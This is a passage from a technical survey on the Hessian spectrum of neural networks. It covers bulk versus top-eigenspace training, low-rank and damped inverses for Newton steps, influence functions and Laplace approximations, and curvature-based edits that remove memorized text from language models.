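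Zakarin and Singh found that this safety margin can disappear. In their bulk-only runs, eigenvalues rose across the spectrum instead of levelling off, gradients grew larger, and training often diverged at larger learning rates. A fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 reached a test accuracy of 40.8%. Bulk-only training from the first step reached at most 41.1%, with one eigenvector removed, and between 19.9% and 32.5% with 20 removed. At a learning rate of 0.01, removing 20 eigenvectors lowered test accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

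A valley whose width varies along its length reproduces the changes in sharpness. Let the loss be

L = ½h(y)x² + f(y)

where x runs across the valley, y runs along it, and h(y) is the steepness of the walls. The Hessian has an off-diagonal entry of h′x, so the top eigenvector tilts slightly towards y. For small x and a large h, the three methods change y by approximately

SGD: −η(f′ + ½h′x²)

top-only: −ηh′x²

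bulk-only: −η(f′ − ½h′x²)

The top-only update always moves y towards gentler walls, because x² is positive on both sides of the valley. The bulk-only update moves down the floor with an added push towards steeper walls. If the walls get steeper further down the valley, as rising sharpness during training suggests, the top-only update also moves slowly uphill, which would explain the slow rise in loss that Song's group observed.

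The SGD line also includes the effect of noise. Fluctuations across the valley give x² a positive average, which adds a steady push towards lower h. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* (ICML 2026) derives a correction term for this kind of push by averaging the gradient over fluctuations in the top directions. Adding the term to full-batch gradient descent made its sharpness evolve more like that of SGD. The paper concludes that the top eigenspace is better understood as where mini-batch noise controls sharpness than as where most of the loss reduction happens.

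The projection experiments are therefore evidence about where the decrease in loss comes from, and someone choosing a learning rate still needs the top eigenvalues. The experiments are also compatible with H_k being an accurate approximation of H. Zakarin and Singh found that, after early training, the top eigenspace held most of the squared Frobenius norm of H in their networks.

### Separate step sizes for steep and flat directions

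Instead of removing either part, an optimizer can scale them separately, replacing an update v with

αPv + γ(I − P)v

In *BSFA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the two factors on a two-layer transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on film-review sentences. Changing α between 0.1 and 3 had little effect on overall training speed, but larger values caused more spikes in the loss. Setting γ to 3 while leaving α at 1 made training much faster. Setting both to 3, which is the same as tripling the learning rate, made training diverge.

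They then used α = 0.5 and γ = 4 with SGD and momentum, recomputing the top eigenspace every ten steps. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100 took 50 epochs to reach the test accuracy that the ordinary optimizer reached in 200. The fourfold gain is in epochs, not running time, since Zhou and colleagues describe the repeated Lanczos runs as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation.

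To reduce computation on larger models, they estimated the steep directions from recent updates, using principal component analysis to find where the updates varied most, and treated each block of parameters separately. This estimate works when the parameters oscillate along the steep directions. The method was about twice as fast as AdamW, a standard variant of Adam, on language models with 72 million and 134 million parameters and on a small vision transformer. These are the largest models in this line of work, but the speedup depends on an estimated subspace, so it doesn't directly test the top eigenspace of H.

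Scaling up the bulk component of the step also requires the bulk eigenvalues to be small enough. For plain gradient descent with γ = 4, the largest bulk eigenvalue must stay below 1/(2η), which is a quarter of the sharpness when the sharpness is 2/η. A spectrum proportional to 1/i would meet this condition with k = 4, so the method doesn't need a gap in the spectrum, but k must be large enough for the top eigenspace to include every direction that the larger step would make unstable.

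Zakarin and Singh tried a similar rule and found that larger steps in the bulk gave lower training losses, but the highest test accuracies came from settings that gave more weight to the top eigenspace. Some settings that gave more weight to the bulk were also competitive, and all the results came from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, so it remains unclear whether faster training in the bulk generally harms test accuracy.

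*DOME* (Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues, 2026) avoids computing the Hessian. Its method tracks the directions in which single-example gradients vary most around the batch average, and removes those directions from each update. With cross-entropy, these directions are close to the top eigenvectors of G when noise dominates the gradient. Removing 100 directions for a ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, and 200 for an 11-million-parameter ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet (200 classes), gave slightly lower training loss and slightly higher accuracy at a given step, with five random seeds for each network. This extends the bulk-only result to cross-entropy and full datasets, although it uses a substitute for the top eigenspace.

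The gain was larger when they compressed gradients, as a distributed system might do to reduce communication. Their compression multiplies the gradient by a random matrix with m rows and later reconstructs all d entries. The expected squared error is about d/m times the gradient's squared length, so if filtering removes 90% of that squared length, it also removes 90% of the expected squared error. Consistent with this, filtering made little difference to accuracy under light compression but raised it substantially under heavy compression. With thousandfold compression on MNIST, the benefit grew until they removed about 100 directions, the square of the number of classes, and declined when they removed many more.

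### Choosing eigenvectors by the gradient

To train networks that solve differential equations, AliAhmad and Shukla used only the Hessian eigenvectors with the largest shares of the squared gradient, whatever their eigenvalues. At each step, they kept enough eigenvectors to account for at least 95% or 99% of the total. In a 1,981-parameter network trained on a wave equation, the selected eigenvectors came from both ends of the spectrum.

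The outcome depended on the method for choosing the step length. A line search, which tries several lengths and accepts one that lowers the loss enough, gave solutions with errors 6% to 21% larger than those of unrestricted gradient descent. With a fixed learning rate, the loss spiked near step 5,000. The 95% selection then shrank to the single sharpest eigenvector, and training made little further progress.

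Ranking directions by gᵢ² can fail because the removable loss also depends on the curvature λᵢ. This ranking favours a high-curvature direction along which the parameters are oscillating, even if little loss remains to be removed there. A line search avoids the problem by rejecting steps that overshoot. Ranking by gᵢ²/λᵢ would correct for curvature but would be unreliable for eigenvalues near zero, where the quadratic model predicts very long steps.

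AliAhmad and Shukla also used the selected directions for Gauss-Newton steps, which divide each gradient component by its curvature in G. On a Poisson equation, a median of 10 to 16 directions was enough to reach solution errors of about one part in a million, similar to those of the full method with a line search. But the restricted runs took 1,300 to 2,600 iterations to bring the training loss below 10⁻⁹, while the full method took 50 to 70.

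A harder test used a network with 6,391 parameters and the Burgers equation, a model of fluid flow in which a shock forms. When directions were selected using the mini-batch gradient, at least 94% of them were among the top 50 eigenvectors. The training loss levelled off between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁴, while the unrestricted runs reached 4 × 10⁻⁷ or lower. Selecting with the full-batch gradient added directions much further down the spectrum. With the strictest threshold, 99.99% of the squared gradient, the loss fell to between 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 7 × 10⁻⁷.

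The lower training losses did not produce consistently better solutions, because the training points were too sparse to resolve the shock. Each configuration ran only once. The restricted runs took about three times as long per iteration as the unrestricted ones, because the method decomposes a full matrix at every step.

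## Inverting the Hessian with a truncated spectrum

Newton steps, influence estimates and the Laplace approximation all multiply a vector by the inverse of H. A truncation H_k has no inverse, so the user must choose how to treat the discarded directions, and that choice can matter more than the number of eigenvectors kept.

### The order of importance after inversion

Inverting H turns each eigenvalue λ into 1/λ, so the 1/i spectrum from the section on choosing the rank, which has a million eigenvalues, becomes 1, 2, 3 and so on up to a million. The top 100 eigenvectors of H account for 99.4% of its squared Frobenius norm but only about a trillionth of the squared Frobenius norm of H⁻¹.

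The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem also applies to H⁻¹, where it selects the eigenvectors with the smallest λ. In this example, even the best 100 hold only 0.03% of the squared norm of H⁻¹, so no rank-100 matrix is close to the inverse. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) raises the same objection to influence methods that keep only the top eigenvectors of H, since these have the smallest eigenvalues in H⁻¹.

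### Do the top eigenvectors give the best low-rank inverse?

Wossnig, Tschiatschek and Zohren (2017), in *Quantum-classical truncated Newton method for high-dimensional energy landscapes*, argued that the top eigenvectors are nevertheless the right ones to keep. They wanted to compute Newton steps from the 10 to 100 largest eigenvalues of a network's Hessian. In support they cited a theorem by Chung, Chung and O'Leary, which they took to mean that the top eigenvectors give the unique best low-rank inverse. The theorem judges a candidate inverse Z by how close ZH is to the identity matrix I:

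‖ZH − I‖_F²

By this measure alone, the top eigenvectors are no better than any others. If Z has rank k, then ZH has rank at most k. All p eigenvalues of the identity equal 1, so any approximation to it of rank at most k has a squared error of at least p − k. Inverting H on any k eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues attains this minimum. For example, if H has eigenvalues 10 and 1, inverting either one alone leaves a squared error of 1. O'Leary (2017) notes in *Approximating Matrices* that the best Z is not unique, and that in spectral norm the zero matrix does as well as any Z of rank below p.

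The top eigenvectors win only after a penalty on the size of Z enters the problem:

‖ZH − I‖_F² + α²‖Z‖_F²

Let z be the value of Z along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. That eigenvector contributes (zλ − 1)² + α²z² to the total, or 1 if Z ignores it. The best value is z = λ/(λ² + α²), which lowers the contribution by

λ² / (λ² + α²)

With α = 0.1, the gain is 0.99 for λ = 1 and 0.0099 for λ = 0.01. As α shrinks to zero, the gains become equal and the penalty only selects the smallest Z among otherwise equally good solutions.

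The penalty is well justified when the data are noisy. Chung and Chung (2016), in *Optimal regularized inverse matrices for inverse problems*, consider recovering an unknown vector x from a noisy measurement Hx + δ. If x has variance 1 and the noise has variance α² in every direction, the penalized error is the expected squared error of the recovered vector. For a Newton step, x is the step from the current point to the minimum, and the measurement is the negative of a noisy gradient.

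The remaining move is unlikely to be equally large in every direction, however, because training removes displacements along steep directions first. If its mean square along an eigenvector is s², the gain becomes

s² × λ²s² / (λ²s² + α²)

With α = 0.01, a direction with curvature 10 and a remaining distance of 0.01 has a gain of 0.0001. A direction with curvature 0.1 and a remaining distance of 1 has a gain of 0.99, about 10,000 times as much. Which eigenvectors are best for a low-rank inverse therefore depends on the vector to recover as well as on H.

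### The damped inverse

Most applications add a damping term γ to every eigenvalue before inverting. If H has no negative eigenvalues, this limits the eigenvalues of the inverse to 1/γ. It also changes which directions matter, because

1/(λ + γ) = 1/γ − λ / [γ(λ + γ)]

and therefore

(H + γI)⁻¹ = (1/γ)I − Σᵢ λᵢ / [γ(λᵢ + γ)] uᵢuᵢᵀ

The first term treats every direction as flat. Each term in the sum then corrects this along one eigenvector, by an amount that grows with λᵢ. Damping thus restores the original order, so the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in H need the largest corrections.

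Replacing H with H_k drops the corrections beyond the k-th and leaves those directions at 1/γ. The correct value along a discarded eigenvector is 1/(λ + γ), so the relative error is

[1/γ − 1/(λ + γ)] / [1/(λ + γ)] = λ/γ

This error is 10% for an eigenvalue a tenth as large as γ, 100% for one equal to γ and 1,000% for one ten times as large. Setting the inverse to zero in the discarded directions gives an error of 100% in each. Truncation is therefore accurate if γ is well above the discarded eigenvalues and those directions keep the value 1/γ. If a discarded eigenvalue is larger than γ, zero is more accurate than 1/γ, but the error is still 100%.

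Hataya and Yamada (2023), in *Nyström Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation*, use a damped low-rank inverse to compute how a validation loss responds to hyperparameters, such as the weights given to training examples. They build H_k from k randomly chosen columns of H instead of its eigenvectors. For a Hessian without negative eigenvalues, they bound the error of the inverse by

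(1/γ) × e/(γ + e)

where e is the spectral norm of H − H_k. If H_k comes from the top eigenvectors, e is λ_{k+1} and the bound equals the largest dropped correction. When γ is much smaller than e, the bound is close to 1/γ and guarantees almost nothing. Hataya and Yamada treat γ as a small constant for numerical stability and expect trained networks' Hessians to be close to low rank. The slowly falling tail that Meterez and colleagues measured in a language model makes this expectation doubtful there.

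Negative eigenvalues can make a damped inverse unstable. With γ = 0.01, an eigenvalue of −0.009 in H becomes 1,000 in the inverse, while −0.011 becomes −1,000. Using G instead of H avoids the problem.

### Effective dimension

With γ = 0.01, exactly 100 eigenvalues of the 1/i spectrum are at least as large as the damping, which makes k = 100 look like a natural choice. But the corrections don't stop there. The correction lowers 1/γ by a fraction λ/(λ + γ), which is 99% for the first eigenvector, 50% for the 100th and still 9% for the 1,000th. The sum of these fractions is the effective dimension:

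d_eff = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + γ)

The effective dimension is about 920 for the million eigenvalues here. The top 100 contribute only 69 of that, and it takes about the top 9,900 to reach half. The effective dimension also depends on the length of the tail, and rises to about 1,610 if the 1/i pattern extends to a billion eigenvalues. Cheng and colleagues' estimate of the number of random directions needed for training has the same form, with 2ε/R² in place of γ.

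Truncation can still be accurate for some vectors when the effective dimension is large. A random vector has most of its length in directions with eigenvalues far below γ, where multiplying by 1/γ is almost exactly right. For this vector, (1/γ)I with 100 eigenvector corrections has a relative error of 0.7%, compared with 1.0% for (1/γ)I alone, so computing the eigenvectors would hardly be worthwhile. Setting the discarded directions to zero gives an error of almost 100%.

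### Newton steps

The update that Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested in 2018 inverts H within the top eigenspace and doesn't move in the bulk:

θ ← θ − H_top⁻¹ g_top

They argued that inverting the Hessian only within its top eigenspace would avoid two problems with Newton's method. The full Hessian is nearly singular, but inversion is easy within the top eigenspace. Newton steps can also climb toward saddle points along directions of negative curvature, but the top eigenvalues were all positive in their networks. They did not test the method.

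On a quadratic loss, this update removes in one step all the loss that the top eigenspace can account for. By the removable-loss formula in the previous section, that is only 8% of the removable loss when the top eigenspace holds 90% of the squared gradient and the curvature ratio is 100. A second step would do nothing, because no gradient would remain in that space. Song and colleagues used ordinary gradient steps in their projection experiments, so they did not test this update directly, but they found that further progress came from the bulk.

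Wossnig and colleagues assumed the opposite, describing the bulk as noise irrelevant to learning the curvature. They proposed either ignoring its eigenvalues or setting them to a small fixed value. For the steep directions they used the saddle-free Newton method of Dauphin and colleagues, which divides the gradient by |λ| instead of λ. The earlier version of the Rosenbrock function, (1 − x)² + 10(y − x²)², shows why the absolute value matters. At the point (0, 1), the gradient along x is −2 and the curvature is 2 − 40 = −38. The Newton step −g/λ is −0.053, which raises the loss, while dividing by 38 gives a step of +0.053, which lowers it.

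A hybrid method takes Newton steps in the top eigenspace and gradient steps in the bulk, as LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter proposed in 1992. The damped inverse of H_k gives such a method, with 1/γ as the learning rate in the bulk. On a quadratic loss, each step multiplies the displacement along a bulk eigenvector by 1 − λ/γ, so training is stable if all the bulk eigenvalues are positive and below 2γ.

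Knowing the top eigenvectors therefore helps mainly by allowing larger steps in every other direction. With the 1/i spectrum, ordinary gradient descent needs a learning rate below 2. The hybrid method with k = 100 and γ = 0.01 uses a learning rate of 100 in the bulk. Along an eigenvector with λ = 0.0001, it removes 1% of the displacement per step, while gradient descent removes at most 0.02%. The advantage is smaller if the spectrum falls more slowly. With eigenvalues proportional to i^(−0.65), 100 eigenvectors raise the largest stable learning rate about 20-fold instead of 100-fold.

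Gradient noise can cancel the benefit of inverting the Hessian. In the two-parameter loss ½(1000x² + y²), suppose mini-batches add a random ±100y to the gradient along x. A full Newton step divides the gradient along x by 1,000, which leaves x at ±0.1y and adds 5y² to the loss. This is ten times the loss along the flat direction and far more than the 0.26y² that noise sustains under SGD with its small learning rate. Even with the exact Hessian, Newton's method therefore still needs averaged gradients or shorter steps along steep directions.

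### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example were missing. Suppose θ minimizes the average loss L over N examples, and one example with loss ℓ gets slightly less weight, so that training minimizes L − (ε/N)ℓ. At the new minimum,

∇L = (ε/N)∇ℓ

Differentiating both sides with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

dθ/dε = (1/N) H⁻¹g_z

where g_z is the gradient of ℓ. Setting ε to 1 removes the example. If g_q is the gradient of some quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test question, removing the example changes that quantity by approximately

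(1/N) g_qᵀH⁻¹g_z

A positive value means that removing the example raises the test loss, so the example was helpful. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use the opposite sign in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* because they add weight to the example. The derivation assumes a strict minimum with a positive definite Hessian. Trained networks rarely meet this condition, so practical methods usually replace H with G + γI.

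Truncation can change the ranking of training examples. For instance, suppose H has eigenvalues 100 and 1, and g_q is (1, 1) in the eigenvector coordinates. Example A has gradient (10, 0) and example B has gradient (0, 1). Their scores are 10/100 = 0.1 and 1/1 = 1, so B has ten times the influence of A. Inverting only the top eigenvalue leaves A at 0.1 but gives B a score of 0.

Effective dimension measures the size of this problem across many examples. An example's self-influence is its score when it is also the query, g_zᵀ(G + γI)⁻¹g_z. If G equals the average of g_zg_zᵀ, as it does when labels are sampled from the model's own predictions, the mean squared gradient along uᵢ is λᵢ. The average self-influence is then Σλᵢ/(λᵢ + γ), which is d_eff. The table gives this average for the 1/i spectrum with γ = 0.01.

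| Approximate inverse | Average self-influence | Share of exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact damped inverse | 920 | 100% |
| No eigenvectors, 1/γ everywhere | 1,439 | 156% |
| Top 100, rest at 1/γ | 990 | 107.5% |
| Top 100, rest at zero | 69 | 7.5% |
| Top 1,000, rest at 1/γ | 930 | 101% |
| Top 1,000, rest at zero | 239 | 26% |

The top eigenvectors are valuable for gradients, though not for random vectors, because gradients have larger components along them. This holds only if the inverse keeps the factor 1/γ in the other directions. Averaging also hides errors for individual pairs of examples whose gradients overlap mainly along eigenvectors just below the cutoff.

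### The Arnoldi method

Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, used the top eigenspace to compute influence for transformers with up to 300 million parameters. Arnoldi iteration, a more general relative of Lanczos iteration, finds the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues once. Each gradient then shrinks to its components along them, and the score is

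Σ_{i≤k} (uᵢᵀg_q)(uᵢᵀg_z) / λᵢ

*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) used 200 iterations and kept about 50 eigenvectors. The method was three to four orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA, an earlier iterative solver, with similar or better accuracy in the paper's tests. The paper applied it to datasets of up to 100 million training examples.

The method sets the inverse to zero in the bulk, and its proponents gave two arguments for this. The first is that an error of ε along a discarded eigenvector raises the quadratic training objective by only ½λε². This is true, but influence concerns the query's loss. If λ is 0.001, an error of 1 raises the training objective by 0.0005, but it changes the query's loss by about 1 if the query's gradient along that eigenvector is 1. The second argument, which is stronger, is that noise in the estimate of H produces a variance proportional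 to 1/λ² in the inverse, so the smallest eigenvalues are the hardest to invert reliably. Damping addresses the same problem without setting the inverse to zero in the bulk.

Their tests also did not directly measure whether the scores predicted the effect of removing examples. In one, they gave random labels to 20% of the examples in a small MNIST dataset and checked whether those examples had high self-influence. Wrongly labelled examples often have large gradients, so a method could find many of them even with a poor approximation of H⁻¹.

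### Evidence from more accurate inverses

Hong and colleagues later found that better approximations of the inverse consistently gave better influence scores in the digit-recognition networks described in the section on computing eigenvectors. The largest loss in score quality came from K-FAC's eigenvalues, so accurate directions are not enough if the curvature assigned to them is wrong. The experiments did not test truncation itself, and the networks were small.

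Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, tested the low-curvature directions more directly. They started from Neumann iteration, the procedure behind LiSSA, which computes x = (G + γI)⁻¹v by repeating

x ← x − α(G + γI)x + αv

Starting from x = 0, m steps recover a fraction 1 − [1 − α(λ + γ)]^m of the correct value along each eigenvector. With a largest eigenvalue of 1, γ = 0.01 and α = 0.9, ten steps recover nearly all of the value along the steepest direction but only 9% along the flattest. Stopping early therefore shrinks the solution along the bulk eigenvectors, much as extra damping would.

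ASTRA multiplies each update by the damped inverse of the EK-FAC approximation, so that steep and flat directions converge at more similar rates. It needed hundreds of iterations, where the unmodified procedure may need thousands. Its influence scores were tested by retraining models on altered datasets and computing the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. The correlation reached about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. On a convolutional network, the averaged scores had a correlation of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC alone.

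Wang and colleagues then restricted the inverse-Hessian product to directions with different levels of curvature and found that the low-curvature components were essential for good influence estimates. This is the strongest evidence here against setting the bulk to zero. The directions came from EK-FAC, so they only approximate the eigenvectors of G, and the experiment doesn't rule out a truncation that keeps 1/γ in the bulk. They also note that accuracy matters more for influence estimates than for training, where an optimizer can often gain more from additional steps that each take little compute.

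### Flat directions and the pseudo-inverse

A pseudo-inverse inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and assigns zero to the others. This resembles the Arnoldi method, but the justification for the pseudo-inverse covers only exactly flat directions. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) derive influence functions without assuming a convex loss. They differentiate the whole training process with respect to an example's weight (unrolled differentiation) and show that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result after long training.

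Near a minimum, with a fixed Hessian and full batches, their recursion for the effect r of the example on the parameters becomes, apart from a factor of 1/N,

r ← (I − ηH)r + ηg_z

This is Neumann iteration without damping. After T steps from r = 0, the effect along an eigenvector with positive λ is

[1 − (1 − ηλ)^T] × (uᵢᵀg_z)/λ

After T training steps at learning rate η, the influence along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ approaches the undamped influence function once T is much larger than 1/(ηλ). For smaller eigenvalues, it is about ηT times the gradient component, so a finite training run behaves roughly like damping with γ = 1/(ηT). At a learning rate of 0.01, 100,000 steps correspond to γ = 0.001.

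If λ is exactly zero and the example has no gradient along that direction, r stays at zero, as it would with a pseudo-inverse. With the usual losses, no training example has a gradient along an exactly flat direction of G, so the value of the inverse there doesn't affect the scores. But at least some training examples have nonzero gradients along a direction with a small positive eigenvalue, so the argument for a pseudo-inverse doesn't justify treating small eigenvalues as zero.

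### A controlled test on language models

Better inverses can improve influence scores without making them a reliable guide to what a language model learned from. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable the scores are for GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full data and another without any sentences that had a chosen property, such as a type of reflexive pronoun or a particular fact. They then checked whether influence scores ranked the removed sentences highly for queries that only the first model answered correctly.

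One study compared plain gradient similarity, which replaces H with the identity, with K-FAC and with TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients. On average, the highest-ranked examples were relevant to the query, but they did not always contain the target property. The results varied with the property, the model size and the method.

Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues did not clearly improve attribution in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, whereas Hong and colleagues found that it did. The two studies measured different things. Sindlinger and colleagues looked for training sentences with a known property, and they first compressed the gradients and scaled them to equal length. None of their three methods kept only the top eigenspace of H, so their results don't show how much truncation worsens attribution in language models.

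### Bayesian uncertainty

The Laplace approximation offers the best theoretical case for using the top eigenvectors in an inverse. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution over the parameters and updates it with data to obtain a posterior. If the prior has variance 1/τ in every direction and H is the Hessian of the average negative log-likelihood over N examples, the approximate posterior covariance is

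(NH + τI)⁻¹ = (1/N)(H + γI)⁻¹, with γ = τ/N

Here the damping γ represents the strength of the prior relative to the data. In directions with λ > γ, the data constrain the parameters more than the prior does.

Spantini, Solonen and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal low-rank approximations of Bayesian linear inverse problems*, looked for the best approximation to the posterior covariance of the form "prior covariance minus a correction of rank k". If the prior has equal variance in all directions, the best correction uses the top k eigenvectors of H, and its terms are exactly those in the damped-inverse formula. The discarded directions keep their prior variance. For other priors, the best directions are those with the highest curvature relative to the prior's precision.

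The result holds for a family of measures based on relative errors in variance, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. One member of the family gives the same distance between two matrices as between their inverses. Frobenius distance is not in the family and lacks this property. Inverting an optimal approximation can therefore give an optimal approximation of the inverse, if the approximation includes the prior and the error measure is relative.

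For the 1/i spectrum with γ = 0.01, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior to the prior is about 49. Correcting the prior's variance along the top 100 eigenvectors reduces the divergence to 15, and correcting it along the top 1,000 reduces the divergence to 2.3. Setting the variance to zero in the discarded directions would make the divergence infinite, because the approximation would treat the parameters as known exactly in the directions that the data constrain least.

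More data make truncation less effective because γ equals τ/N. With τ = 1, a γ of 0.01 corresponds to 100 training examples. With a million examples, γ is 0.000001, no larger than the smallest eigenvalue in the spectrum, and the effective dimension is about 693,000. Even the best correction with 100 eigenvectors, which the theorem gives, then lowers the divergence by only 0.13%.

Spantini and colleagues proved the result for linear models with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. For a neural network, it gives the best low-rank correction to the Laplace approximation, which may itself be far from the true posterior.

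## Finding what each part of the spectrum does in a trained model

Curvature describes how a change to the weights affects the average loss, but not which of the network's abilities it affects. To find out, researchers alter the part of a trained network's weights that lies in one band of the spectrum and then test the network on separate tasks. Most of the progress late in training comes from low-curvature directions, so these directions probably affect what the finished network can do.

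### Expressing weights in a curvature basis

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this method to look for memorized text in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They estimated curvature with K-FAC from about 20 million tokens.

Let vⱼ be the eigenvectors of K-FAC's input covariance for a layer, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and let uᵢ be those of its output-gradient covariance, with eigenvalues λᵢ. The layer's weight matrix W is then a sum of simple matrices:

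W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

K-FAC assigns the curvature λᵢμⱼ to the direction uᵢvⱼᵀ. The edit ranks the directions by curvature, keeps the highest until they reach a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the weight matrix's coefficients Cᵢⱼ along the other directions to zero. This truncates the weights themselves, whereas H_k truncates only the Hessian.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 9 and 1 for the inputs and 4 and 1 for the outputs. Their products give the curvatures of the four directions, which are 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first direction has 72% of the total curvature, so a 60% threshold keeps only that direction, and the edit removes the coefficients of the other three. Removing a flat direction can still matter if its coefficient is large.

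Before editing the model, Merullo and colleagues compared its activations on memorized and other text. At the input to the feed-forward block in layer 22 of 32, activations were 23% larger on memorized text along the bottom half of the eigenvectors, and 26% larger on other text along the top tenth. This partly follows from the choice of basis. The leading eigenvectors of the input covariance are directions in which ordinary text produces large activations, so any unusual text may have relatively small activations there.

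### Effects on recitation, arithmetic and reasoning

The edit gives more direct evidence. Merullo and colleagues applied it to two of the three weight matrices in the feed-forward blocks of layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. They then gave the model 64 tokens from passages it had memorized and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. A second test used the last eight tokens of historical quotations.

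The edit was compared with two alternatives. One removes the weakest components of the weights' singular value decomposition (SVD), without using curvature. The other, BalancedSubnet, trains on examples of text the model should forget and learns which weights to switch off. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures general damage to the model.

| OLMo-2 7B | Passages reproduced | Quotations reproduced | Perplexity |
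|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The K-FAC edit suppressed quotations that weren't used to choose its settings much better than BalancedSubnet did. But the SVD edit did about as well as K-FAC with slightly lower perplexity, so the result for this model is weak evidence that curvature in particular separates memorized text from other text. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on the 1-billion-parameter version, which reproduced 27.7% of quotations after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit.

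The curvature removed by the edit was also not negligible, since the deleted directions held up to 40% of each edited matrix's estimated trace. The rise in perplexity corresponds to an increase of 0.18 in the average loss. The edit also left some memorized text in the model. Shifting the position of the prompts doubled the average length of exactly reproduced text, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

Other abilities changed by very different amounts.

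| Task | Before | After K-FAC edit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% | 101% |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Facts about named entities (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
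| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 63% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |

In one word problem, the edited model used the same reasoning as before and correctly reached the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. General damage probably does not explain the arithmetic losses, because BalancedSubnet raised perplexity more and still scored 61.0% on the word problems. The researchers reported no task scores for the SVD edit, which would be needed to isolate the role of curvature.

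The results also don't explain why arithmetic depends on these directions. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorized individual sums or uses a precise general procedure that few texts require.

Memorization is easier to identify in their experiment with vision transformers, because they gave 10% of the training images random labels that the 86-million-parameter classifier could learn only by memorizing. Editing the first and last feed-forward blocks in the curvature basis reduced the share of these labels it predicted from 81.6% to 3.5%. The network then gave the true label for 66.5% of the same images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. In this experiment the curvature basis had a clear advantage over SVD, which removed as many of the random labels but recovered fewer true ones (58.9%) and raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%.

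### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier research linked memorized examples to high curvature, but this edit targets memorization at the flat end of the spectrum. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an article by Goodfire, the company behind the study, explains that the earlier research measured the loss on a single example, while K-FAC averages over many.

Suppose only one example in a million, a memorized one, uses a certain direction, and its loss has a curvature of 1,000 there. The average loss then has a curvature of 0.001 along that direction. Moving 0.1 along it raises the memorized example's loss by 5 and the average loss by 0.000005. A second direction, with a curvature of 1 on every example, is a thousand times sharper in the average loss, although it is a thousand times flatter for the memorized example.

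Merullo and colleagues write that such individual directions largely cancel in the average. In the Gauss-Newton matrix, averaging dilutes these directions but can't cancel them, because with the usual losses no example contributes negative curvature. Some of the earlier studies also measured curvature with respect to the inputs instead of the weights, so they provide only indirect evidence about weight directions.

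Cross-entropy is another reason the loss can look flat. As in the two-cluster softmax model, the curvature along the margin between two scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the wrong answer. Once training has reduced p to 0.001, the curvature is only about 0.001. Lowering the margin by 10 then raises the loss by about 3.1, but the second-order Taylor expansion predicts a rise of only 0.06. The loss on a confidently memorized answer can therefore look flat, even when measured on that example alone, and a large edit can still erase the answer.

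### Moving a classifier along its outlier eigenvectors

Vigna and Bontemps (2026), in *Hessian Surgery*, worked at the other end of the spectrum, moving the weights along the top eigenvectors of H. They started with a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.9% overall but only 68.6% for cats and 69.0% for dogs. They computed nine leading eigenvectors, eight of them with clear outlier eigenvalues, and measured how a small step along each eigenvector qᵢ changes the accuracy on each class j:

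Sᵢⱼ = [accⱼ(θ + εqᵢ) − accⱼ(θ − εqᵢ)] / 2ε

Moving one way along the top eigenvector raised accuracy on cats, frogs and dogs and lowered it on planes and horses. An optimizer used these measurements to choose a combination of the nine directions that favoured the weak classes, while limiting the step length and the predicted losses for the strong classes. The researchers recomputed the eigenvectors after each step and undid steps that clearly made the classes less balanced or hurt one class too much.

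Eight such steps raised accuracy on 5,000 held-out images to 76.1% for cats and 74.9% for dogs. Accuracy on horses fell by 6.5 percentage points, and overall accuracy barely changed, at 84.7%. The standard deviation of accuracy across classes fell from 8.57 to 5.52 percentage points.

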